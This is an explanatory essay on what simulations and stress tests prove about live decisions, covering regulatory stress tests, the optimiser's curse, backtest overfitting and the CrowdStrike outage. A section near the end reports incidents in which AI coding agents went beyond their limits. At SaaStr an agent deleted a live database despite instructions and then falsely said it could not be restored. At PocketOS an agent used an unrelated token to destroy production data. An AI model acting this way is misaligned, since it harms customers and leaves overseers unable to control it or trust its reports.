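Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a $180,000 loan. In OFHEO's scenario, the house rises to $204,000 and is worth about $181,600 at its lowest point. Leaving aside repayments and selling costs, a family that loses its income can sell at any time and clear the debt. If the house instead falls 18% from its purchase price, it is worth $164,000, which is $16,000 less than the family owes.

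OFHEO also followed a "no new business" rule, so it tested only the loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included those loans. Frame and colleagues found that, even with a better model and the actual fall in house prices, the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which they do not find believable.

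The omission was deliberate. In 2002, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, advised against including future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative. They would be, but leaving future loans out amounts to assuming that the companies stop lending on the day of the test. A digital twin has the same gap if it holds an organisation's later decisions fixed. For example, testing the grocery chain's order rule on today's products reveals little about how the rule would perform in a year when the chain's buyers switch to more perishable ones.

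### What an updated test would have shown

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business. In one version they re-estimated the model every quarter on the previous seven years of data, which cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. In another version they also added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county-level house prices. The unemployment and house-price data helped most.

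They then worked out when each version would first have projected losses above 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital that the law already required for guarantees.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| original, never updated | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | almost a year earlier |
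| re-estimated, with added data | second quarter of 2007 | third quarter of 2006 |

The middle column is the fairer guide to what OFHEO could have achieved, because the third requires a house-price path that nobody knew in 2006. With a better model and its own mild scenario, OFHEO would have had a warning more than a year before the government took over the companies. Frame and colleagues acknowledge that acting on an early warning would have been painful, because the companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly or cut back their business. Mortgages would have become harder to get, which might have made the crisis worse.

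Frame and colleagues also caution that a scenario milder than later events does not by itself prove that a test was badly designed. A scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail might cost more than the added stability was worth. The national fall in house prices had no precedent in the available indices and surprised most of the market, including the credit rating agencies. They do think the price rise at the start of the scenario can fairly be criticised without hindsight, because research had already shown that mortgages are most at risk in their early years.

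### Publishing the test

OFHEO's failure to update its model had a lot to do with how open the test was. The law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO published every scenario, equation and parameter, and its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be "a black box". This allowed investors to check the test and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to plan for it.

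But any material change now meant proposing a new rule, collecting comments and publishing everything again. The companies could also see which risks the model captured poorly. Frame and colleagues argue that this would have allowed the companies to take on more of those risks, but do not show that they did so on purpose. Politics also made updating harder. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year.

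The Federal Reserve used to publish its scenarios each year but described its models only in part. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, business groups sued over this, claiming that it broke the law on how agencies make rules. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models in full and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models.

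Its own staff, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), expected in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* that publishing the models would lead outsiders to suggest improvements and help banks plan better. They also warned of a "model monoculture", in which everyone comes to rely on similar models and shares their blind spots. Publication could also delay changes to the models while risks build up in areas the test treats mildly.

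Under the proposed timetable, the Federal Reserve would release draft scenarios around 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments and settle the final version by 15 February, up to about four months later. To make room for this, the test would start from the banks' position on 30 September instead of 31 December. A model change would count as material if it could shift any bank's capital ratio under stress by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

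The Federal Reserve may still avoid OFHEO's worst mistake. Aiken and colleagues define a model change as a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one, so staff could apparently re-estimate a model on newer data without waiting for comments. The scenario also changes each year and is much harsher than OFHEO's. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed unemployment of 10%, a fall of about 30% in house prices and a fall of 39% in commercial property prices (Federal Reserve, 2026).

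Public comments have already led to two provisions of the final rules, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test, so that it could first use the comments to correct its models. Until then, a bank that takes on more risk won't see this part of its requirement rise.

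*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. From 2028, the board will average each bank's two most recent results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, gives the Federal Reserve's estimate that the changes will cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially affecting the total. Averaging also weakens genuine warnings. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 5%, the average rises only to 4% in the first year. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility. However, tuning should become a little harder, because banks with large trading operations will face two market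 shocks each year and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

A company that tests its own software can compromise more easily than a regulator. The grocery chain could tell a supplier of ordering software how it builds its scenarios but keep a few of them secret until the supplier delivers. Once the supplier sees the results, those scenarios are no longer secret, so the chain needs new ones for the next version.

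## Why the best-scoring plan tends to disappoint

Once someone has chosen the scenarios, the software scores every plan and picks the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even if the scoring method is right on average for each plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday example of a shopper who picks the checkout lane that looks fastest, which tends to be slower than expected.

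### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company simulates several plans, each with a true value of zero. The errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 million. The company looks only at the highest score, which belongs to the plan with the most favourable error.

The highest score averages 0.85 million with three plans, 1.54 million with ten, and 3.24 million with 1,000. Simulation makes it easy to try the extra 990 plans, but in this case they only add another 1.7 million to the overestimate.

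If the errors come only from randomness between runs, four times as many runs would halve them, and the estimate for the best-scoring of 1,000 plans would then be 1.62 million.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that also covers plans of different value, provided each score is right on average. W is the plan with the highest score, B is the plan that is truly best, and a plan's error is its score minus its true value. W's score is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher, so W's error is at least as high as B's. Which plan is B does not depend on the scores, so B's error averages zero. W's error must therefore average zero or more.

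*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that illusory gains also add up over many small decisions. Suppose each of the grocery chain's 200 shops picks the better-scoring of two shelf layouts. The layouts make no difference to profit, and each score has an error of 1,000 a year. The better score averages about 560, so head office expects a total gain of 112,000 that doesn't exist. Planning software that costs 100,000 a year would then seem to pay for itself.

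According to the post, the plan with the highest score may still be the company's best choice, even though the curse tends to inflate that score.

### When picking the winner still pays

Choosing between plans doesn't help if they are all equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three plans with evenly spaced true values. The table applies their results to scores with an error of 1 million.

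| Gap between one plan and the next | Chance of picking the best plan | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 0.85 million |
| 1 million | 73% | 0.54 million |
| 2 million | 92% | 0.21 million |
| 3 million | 98% | 0.07 million |

With a gap of 1 million, the plans are worth −1 million, zero and 1 million. A company that picks the plan with the highest score earns about 0.68 million on average, compared with zero if it picks at random. But the winning score averages 1.22 million, so the company gets little more than half of what it expected.

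Choosing the best-scoring plan therefore works well when the true differences between plans are large compared with the errors in their scores. This may well be the case for a company deciding whether to close a warehouse or build a second one, but probably not for a company testing 1,000 small variations of the same delivery schedule.

The disappointment figures in the table come from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrected the original paper after a consultant pointed out a mistake in its simulation. The original gave 0.22 million for a gap of 1 million, less than half the correct figure.

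### Errors that plans share

Scores from the same model rarely have independent errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field, whose scores all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, all the scores rise together, so the error doesn't favour any one plan.

Shared errors therefore weaken the curse. If the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ, the expected disappointment among equally good plans is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten plans, a correlation of 0.75 halves it from 1.54 million to 0.77 million.

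A constant bias is a separate problem. If the model overstates the value of every plan by 2 million, the ranking stays the same but the winner falls short by an extra 2 million. Comparing the plans with each other won't reveal the bias, and the company may go ahead with the winner when it should have done nothing.

If the bias affects some plans more than others, the search will favour those plans. The strawberry price model, for example, attributed the whole summer rise in sales to the lower price. A program that used this model to test every possible winter price would choose about 3.10 a box and predict a daily profit of 361. If the season model is right, the shop would make about 248 a day, less than the 300 it makes now.

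### Discounting the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is an estimate of what such plans are usually worth. In the simplest case, where both true values and errors follow bell curves, the adjusted value is

prior average + w × (score − prior average), with w = V/(V + E)

V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true values, and E is the variance of the errors. Noisier scores make w smaller and move the adjusted value closer to the prior average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

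Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million, and the scores again have an error of 1 million. Then w is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The best-scoring of ten plans has an average score of 1.72 million and an average true value of 0.34 million. Its adjusted score also averages 0.34 million, so the average disappointment disappears. If the true values instead had a standard deviation of 2 million, w would be 0.8. The best score would average 3.44 million and the plan's true value 2.75 million, so the company would lose much less by believing the score.

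If all the scores are equally noisy and the plans share a prior, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. Otherwise it can change which plan comes first. Suppose the prior has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 million. A bold plan scores 3 million with an error of 3 million, while a familiar one scores 2 million with an error of 0.5 million. Shrinkage reduces the bold plan's score to 0.3 million and the familiar plan's to 1.6 million, so the company should choose the familiar plan.

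Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. A company that has kept the scores of its past plans can compare them with the results, but it has no such record for a new kind of plan. If the prior is too optimistic, some of the disappointment remains, and if it is too pessimistic, the company rejects good plans.

Online businesses have the same problem with A/B tests, randomised experiments that compare versions of a product. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) warn that the experiments a company selects for launch often exaggerate the benefit, and they propose a form of shrinkage to correct this. The term "winner's curse" originally referred to auctions and contract bidding, where the lowest bidder for a contract has often underestimated the cost. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends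 on the decision-maker's goal, such as an accurate value for the chosen option or the least regret over the choice.

### Choosing and scoring with the same model

One safeguard is to choose the plan with half of the data and score it with the other half. This works if the scores are right on average, but it can fail when the model is biased, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*.

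A warehouse can illustrate their simplest example. Suppose the number of orders it handles rises steadily until the building is 95% full, then drops to zero at 100% because nobody can move. An analyst with data spread evenly from empty to full fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line fits fairly well, with a typical error of 13% of the peak. The software then selects 100% as the best level and predicts 97.5% of the peak, but the warehouse would handle no orders at that level. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

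A flexible machine-learning model could learn the bend in the curve, but to avoid fitting noise, such models pull uncertain estimates towards zero or towards each other, which introduces another bias. Bastani and colleagues imagine an agency that has sent nearly all refugees to city B rather than city A. In their example, speaking the language well helps people find work equally in both cities. The data can't show whether it helps everywhere or only in B, so the model attributes half of the benefit to each explanation. People who speak the language poorly then seem to have better prospects in A. The software sends them there and reports a gain, although the move makes no difference. A second model trained on fresh data would make the same mistake and appear to confirm the gain.

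Bastani and colleagues tested this on a simulation of refugee placement in the United States, which they designed so that no assignment could raise expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees in 43 places and used them to assign 1,000 more. Using a method that Bansak and co-authors published in 2018, they still estimated a rise in employment of about 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had claimed gains of 22–75%.

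These results show that this way of scoring would produce a large estimated gain whether or not there was a real one. As Bastani and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the published placement methods fail. After receiving the criticism, Bansak and co-authors produced new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes.

Such estimates use only the cases in which a past random decision matched the new plan, and give more weight to the less likely matches. They are right on average but very noisy. If all 43 places were equally common, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would be in the place that the new plan chose for them. An organisation with a moderate amount of data may therefore have to choose between a precise but biased estimate and an unbiased one that is too imprecise to base a decision on.

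Researchers often estimate the gain from a plan with the same kind of model that chose it. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. Of the 55 they found, 53 estimated the gain with the same kind of model that had chosen the plan, and 35 of those used exactly the same model. Most used simple statistical models, and only five used machine learning. The sample comes from a single journal, and a plan may still bring a real gain even if the estimate is too high. But a manager who receives an estimate like this from a vendor should ask whether it came from the model that chose the plan, or one like it.

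### Overfitting to past prices

Trading offers some of the clearest evidence, because prices are public and results arrive quickly. A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past prices. Overfitting means fitting a rule to chance patterns in the data instead of lasting ones. The rules in this part are mostly fixed formulas, not AI.

Traders often judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return minus that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. With one year of data, the measured yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule has a standard deviation of about 1. The earlier figures therefore apply, and the best of ten worthless rules will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5.

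More data reduces the illusion. With y years, the expected best result is divided by √y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use this to calculate a minimum backtest length. If M is the expected highest value among N independent draws from a standard bell curve, and S is the Sharpe ratio that luck alone should not be expected to reach, then

minimum length in years = (M/S)², which is less than 2 ln N/S²

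For a Sharpe ratio of 1, two years of data allow about seven attempts and five years allow 45. A trader who tries 1,000 rules needs 10 to 11 years of data. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, so it is too strict for 1,000 near-copies of one rule. A backtest that meets the required length may still be overfit.

Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices to show how convincing a worthless result can look. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day to start trading, the time to hold, the loss at which to stop, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version traded on the 11th business day of each month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. That test would be valid for a single attempt, but it didn't account for the other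 8,799. Sellers rarely disclose how many versions they tried, and an investor can't judge the result without that number.

A companion paper by the same four researchers, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), measures the problem as the probability that the version with the best result on one part of the data ranks below the median on another part. The method splits the record in many ways, swaps the two parts and counts how often this happens. If all the versions are noise, the winner is equally likely to land anywhere in the second ranking, so the probability is about 50%. A higher figure means that choosing the winner does worse than choosing at random. This can happen when gains tend to reverse, because the version that profited most from a temporary rise then loses most when it ends. A low figure shows only that the winner usually stays in the top half of the ranking. If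 all the versions are bad, the winner may still lose money.

### Marketed strategies after launch

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared backtests with later results for strategies that investment banks sold to clients. The strategies followed formulas that left managers no discretion. The study started with about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 that were distinct and had enough data, according to *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests but 0.31 in live use between 2005 and 2015, according to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. The study's abstract, reproduced in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), gives the median fall as 73%.

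One would expect this if banks test many strategies and sell the ones with the best backtests. But the years after 2005 included a financial crisis, and some strategies may have stopped working because too many investors copied them. The comparison alone can't separate these causes. The median strategy still had a positive Sharpe ratio, so the strategies may have had a real advantage that the backtests greatly exaggerated. The study is also a decade old and provides no direct evidence about learned models.

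### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a test uses information that nobody would have had at the time of the decision. Suppose the grocery chain notices that last year's heatwave emptied its shelves, adds a heatwave allowance to its order rule and then tests the rule on last year's sales. The rule will do very well because the chain already knew about the heatwave when it wrote the rule.

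Many analysts try to prevent this by setting aside part of the data, called a hold-out, until the rule is finished. Bailey and colleagues doubt that this works for public data. An experienced trader already knows how markets behaved during the hold-out period and may use that knowledge without meaning to. Anyone who tries another rule after a poor result on the hold-out is also using the hold-out to choose the rule. The hold-out may also be too small, since a common guideline is to have at least 1,000 observations in total, or nearly 20 years of data for a strategy that trades once a week.

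Language models make leakage much harder to avoid. If a company tests a trading agent on prices from 2020, its language model was probably trained on thousands of articles about the pandemic and the market crash that followed. Telling the agent to ignore everything after January 2020 doesn't remove that information from the model. Hiding company names and dates may help, but the model could still recognise a famous crash from the shape of the prices.

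The cleanest solution is to test only on events after the model's training data ends, but this leaves little to test on. If the training data ended a year ago, the company has only one year of prices to use. By Bailey and colleagues' formula, that is too short even for seven attempts, and a developer can easily try seven prompts in an afternoon. When the company switches to a newer model, the usable period starts again from the later date when that model's training data ends.

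## What a passed test proves about live decisions

Suppose a company chooses one plan in advance, and the plan passes a test on data that played no part in the choice. Sellers of simulation software often describe such a plan as safe to carry out. The credit-scoring company FICO advertises its simulation product as a "risk-free learning environment" that clarifies what a company's actions will do in live operation. FICO says customers can make major changes quickly without worrying about surprises. ISB promises managers a "risk-free virtual setting", and a paper by Barat and colleagues has "risk free" in its title.

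The phrase can mean either that running the simulation harms nobody or that acting on its result is safe. A trainee pilot can crash in a flight simulator without getting hurt, but a perfect landing there doesn't guarantee one at the airport. Costigan and Escobosa mostly mean the first, since they imagine leaders trying out a radical reorganisation without endangering real revenue, reputations or jobs. Carrying out the reorganisation would still put all three at risk.

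### What has to be true for the result to hold

A passed test makes the live decision safe only if all of these assumptions hold:

- The model responds to the plan as the real organisation would.
- The scenarios cover the conditions that the plan will meet.
- The live software is the same as the tested software, with the same settings, data feeds and permissions.
- Conditions don't change between the test and the action.

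The strawberry models showed how the first assumption can fail, since both matched every past sales figure but only one could be right about the price cut. The model may also simulate a different plan from the one somebody asked for. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, used a language model to turn an operator's requests into plans for four simulated robot lines that sort surgical instruments. A digital twin then ran the plans, and software checked the results against the required output. The system caught seven of eight invalid requests, but one mistranslated priority rule reached the simulation. Such a plan can pass every later check and still not be what the operator wanted. Ko and Lin also say they have not yet compared the twin with independent physical measurements.

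Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac illustrate the risk of the second assumption. They passed their regulator's stress test every quarter until the government had to rescue them.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. The grocery chain might test its order rule on a tidy file of last year's sales, while the live version reads the tills directly, including one that reports some sales twice. The test would then cover the formula but not the data feed. The live software may also be a newer version, or have permissions it lacked in the test.

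Nobody can fully check the fourth assumption in advance, because it concerns the future. A company can shorten the gap between test and launch, but the launch itself may change conditions. If the telephone company's rivals answer its new offer with a better one, its customers face a different choice from the one simulated.

### How much a clean record proves

Even if all four assumptions hold, a finite number of successful runs can't prove that a plan never fails. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for such cases. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

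The derivation is short. If a plan fails in a share p of independent runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. For a small number of runs, n, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With n = 1, the telephone company's one accurately predicted campaign is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

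The rule assumes that the runs resemble the days on which the company will use the plan. Suppose a share q of real days lies outside the simulated conditions. The test provides no information about those days, so in the worst case the plan fails on all of them. The limit becomes

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

| Clean runs | No real days outside the simulated conditions | 0.1% outside | 1% outside |
|---|---|---|---|
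| 100 | 3.00% | 3.10% | 3.97% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

Suppose the grocery chain counts an order as a failure if the software orders nothing, or ten times the usual amount. Its 200 shops place 73,000 orders a year. After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is about 22 failed orders a year if the simulation covers all real days, and about 750 if it misses 1% of them. Another 990,000 clean runs would only reduce the higher limit from 750 to 730. Adding scenarios until the simulation misses 0.5% of days would reduce that limit to about 390.

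The simulation can't measure q, but the chain could go through last year's records and count the days when something happened that no scenario included. Even if it found none in 365 days, the same rule would only show that q is below about 0.8%, assuming the days are independent.

The number of runs can also be misleading. If the software replays the same 365 days with slightly different random numbers, 10,000 runs contain far less information than 10,000 different days. Choosing a plan because it passed is another problem. Out of 1,000 plans that each fail 5% of the time, about six will get through 100 runs without a failure. A company that keeps those six will believe that each fails less than 3% of the time, when the true rate for each is still 5%.

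### An upper limit is not a best guess

The rule can also make a plan look worse than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that decision-makers who use such limits in later calculations out of caution may make worse decisions. Suppose the grocery chain's old software is known to fail on 1% of orders, and a new version has passed 100 runs. A manager who compares the new version's limit of 3% with the old version's 1% will reject the new version, mainly because it has had few tests.

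An expected failure rate would make the comparison fairer, but that rate depends on what the manager believed beforehand. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible, the expected rate after 100 clean runs is 1/102, or 0.98%. The Jeffreys prior, another common way of representing ignorance, gives 0.50%. The paper therefore recommends using whatever real information is available, which here might be the record of earlier software updates.

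Adding up several limits exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If a pipeline has ten steps and each has passed 1,000 separate runs, the limit for each step is 0.3%, and the ten limits add up to 3%. But all ten steps would be extremely unlikely to pass if they were all that bad, so the right limit for the ten together is 0.3%.

This more favourable figure covers only faults inside a step. Two steps can each work as designed and still fail when connected, for example if one outputs weights in pounds and the other reads them as kilograms.

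### Several checks with the same blind spot

Companies often respond to doubts about a test by adding another one. How much this helps depends on whether the tests miss the same faults. Suppose three independent tests each miss 10% of faulty plans. Out of 1,000 faulty plans, 100 get past the first test, 10 past the second and one past the third.

Now suppose all the checks use the same simulator, which can't represent the cause of 80 of the 1,000 faults. The first check still misses 100 plans, made up of those 80 and 20 others. The second catches nearly all of the 20 but none of the 80, which will pass any number of further checks.

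When the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update in July 2024, several of its checks shared a blind spot. The faulty file contained pattern-matching rules, not an AI system. CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from the machine-learning models in its Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the error. In February 2024 the company released a version of the sensor that could use a new type of rule. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Any rule that needed the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of the list and crash Windows.

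The mistake got through several layers of testing:

- Automated tests used 12 fixed cases, which staff had chosen to represent normal use. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the field.
- On 5 March the new type passed a stress test on a range of operating systems. The test used a rule that matched every possible value, so it didn't reveal the missing field either.
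- Between 5 March and 24 April, CrowdStrike released four rules of this type to customers. They worked as expected, again with wildcards in the 21st field.
- A program called the Content Validator checked each new rule before release. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, the same mistake as in the definition.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them needed the 21st field. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says staff relied on the March stress test, the Content Validator and the earlier successful releases. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack.

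Running the 12 cases a million times would not have exposed the fault, because they all missed it in the same way. The four successful releases were also weak evidence. Even if they had been a fair sample of future rules, the exact formula would have given an upper limit of 53% on the failure rate.

Comparing the number of fields in the definition with the number in the sensor's code would have caught the mistake. CrowdStrike wrote such a check on the day of the crash. It also began testing every new rule before release and added tests that put a specific value in each field. These changes probably did more than repeating the old tests could have.

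If three programs simulate a price cut using the same price model of strawberry sales, they will give matching results, which may all be wrong. A short trial in a few shops would be a better second check than another program that uses that model.

### Test environments that can change live systems

The narrower claim that running a test harms nobody is true only if the test environment is separate from live operations. Some of the literature uses words such as "sandboxed" loosely. Barat and colleagues apply that one to A/B tests, which involve real customers. ISB describes a Tesla digital twin that automatically changes workflows on the factory floor, so it can do real damage however safe its experiments look on screen.

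A system that people believe is a test environment may be connected to live data. In July 2025, SaaStr, an online community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit that writes and runs code from plain English instructions. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The preview and live versions used the same database, although SaaStr's staff had assumed they used different ones. SaaStr says it had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, but the platform had no way to enforce this. The agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, then recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

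Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still see customers' records, but a mistaken command can't delete the originals.

Separate databases are not enough if the agent can find a way from one to the other. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a staging environment, a copy of its system for trying out changes. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with login details. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

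The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, and the backups seemed to be gone too. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

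*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the staging and live volumes had the same name. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the shared name makes this one plausible.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to certain tasks or environments. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. He also says that Railway recovered all the data, and Crane has since confirmed that it was restored, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

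The two accounts agree on how the deletion got past Railway's protections. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to an older interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway's chief executive told Crane that this shouldn't have been possible and that the company had automated tests for it. Whatever those tests covered, the command still worked. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

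Companies that build AI models have had similar problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models being tested had reached the systems of real organisations.

An organisation can check whether its test environment is separate from its live system by trying to delete a dummy live record with every password and token stored in the test environment. If the record disappears, the environment isn't separate. This check would probably have exposed the problem at both SaaStr and PocketOS, although it covers only the routes someone thinks to try.

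### The alternative to testing

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that companies have to make decisions anyway and that untested ones are usually riskier, so even a flawed simulation may be better than a manager's guess. Barat and colleagues argue that decisions based purely on intuition suffer from human bias, and that testing changes on the real business may have irreversible consequences.

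Simulations do find faults. Costigan and Escobosa report that Salesforce's engineers tested a voice product on simulated customer calls before launching it. The AI agents had trouble with regional dialects, people talking over each other and callers whose tone changed during the conversation. The engineers could work on these problems before any customer encountered them. In Ko and Lin's experiment, the system rejected two batches of plans because they failed the output requirements.

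A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. If a voice agent can't understand a simulated Scottish caller, the engineers have something specific to investigate. They should check that the fault isn't in the simulation, because a good plan can also fail in a bad model. If the agent understands every simulated caller, it may still misunderstand real callers in ways that nobody simulated.

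How much a test reduces risk depends on how many faults it finds. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposed changes are harmful, and a test stops 14 of them without rejecting any good ones. The company then makes 86 changes, of which 6, or 7%, are harmful, compared with 20% without the test. That is a large improvement, but a change that passes the test still has a 7% chance of being harmful. If the company becomes bolder and proposes 300 changes of the same quality, 18 harmful ones will get through, almost as many as the 20 it would have made originally without the test. It will also make three times as many good changes, so this may still be worthwhile.

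These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Ko and Lin acknowledge that they haven't yet measured whether their system reduces wrong decisions overall. To do so, they would need to compare similar decisions made with and without it.

The evidence supports using simulations to find some mistakes cheaply and to compare plans under stated conditions, as long as the simulations cannot affect live operations. A plan that passes is usually a better choice than an untested one. Costigan and Escobosa come close to this position when they write that simulations "are not crystal balls" and are valuable because they explore possibilities more rigorously than intuition allows. For the grocery chain, an accurate approval note might record that the order software ran for 10,000 simulated days without a failed order, that the simulation included heatwaves and holidays, and that nobody tested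 a missing sales file or a warehouse strike.

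## How test results make decision-makers overconfident

A manager who reads that the order software passed 10,000 simulated days may well remember the number and forget that nobody tested a warehouse strike. People tend to be too sure of their judgments even without a simulation. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which answers that people gave with absolute certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. The participants were willing to bet money on these answers. A good test result can increase this confidence further, and the winning plan's score is usually inflated as well.

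### Why simulated results are easy to believe

People who explain or imagine how something could happen then think it more likely. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Koehler, proposes that this explanation effect occurs because people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, which information they look for and how they judge it, so they give other possibilities less weight.

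Koehler argues that any task in which people treat a possibility as true produces the effect. If so, simulations should produce it too, because anyone who follows one has to accept its assumptions while it runs. Suppose the strawberry price model, which ignores the season, predicts that a price cut will raise winter sales to 180 boxes a day. A manager asks why, and the analyst says that shoppers like a bargain. The explanation sounds convincing but isn't evidence that the model is right. It is also very simple, and Tešić and Hahn note that simplicity makes explanations more believable.

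Detail can make a forecast look more accurate, although each extra detail is another thing that could be wrong. If a forecast depends on five independent assumptions, each 80% likely to hold, all five will hold only 33% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult questions, then saw an AI's answer and later its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

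Decision-makers who see only a precise number on a dashboard may also not realise what it depends on. The grocery chain's order rule has an expected profit of 372 a day in each shop, but only if average demand is 100 units. With the same order of 117 units, the expected profit is about 329 if average demand is 90, and about 408 if it is 110.

Agreement between several systems can also raise people's confidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made judgments with advice from a panel of AIs. On one task, their average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the panel was unanimous and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when it was split. But unanimity is weak evidence if the advisers are copies of the same model. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that three different language models made better forecasts after reviewing each other's work, while identical models did not.

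### Experiments with scenarios

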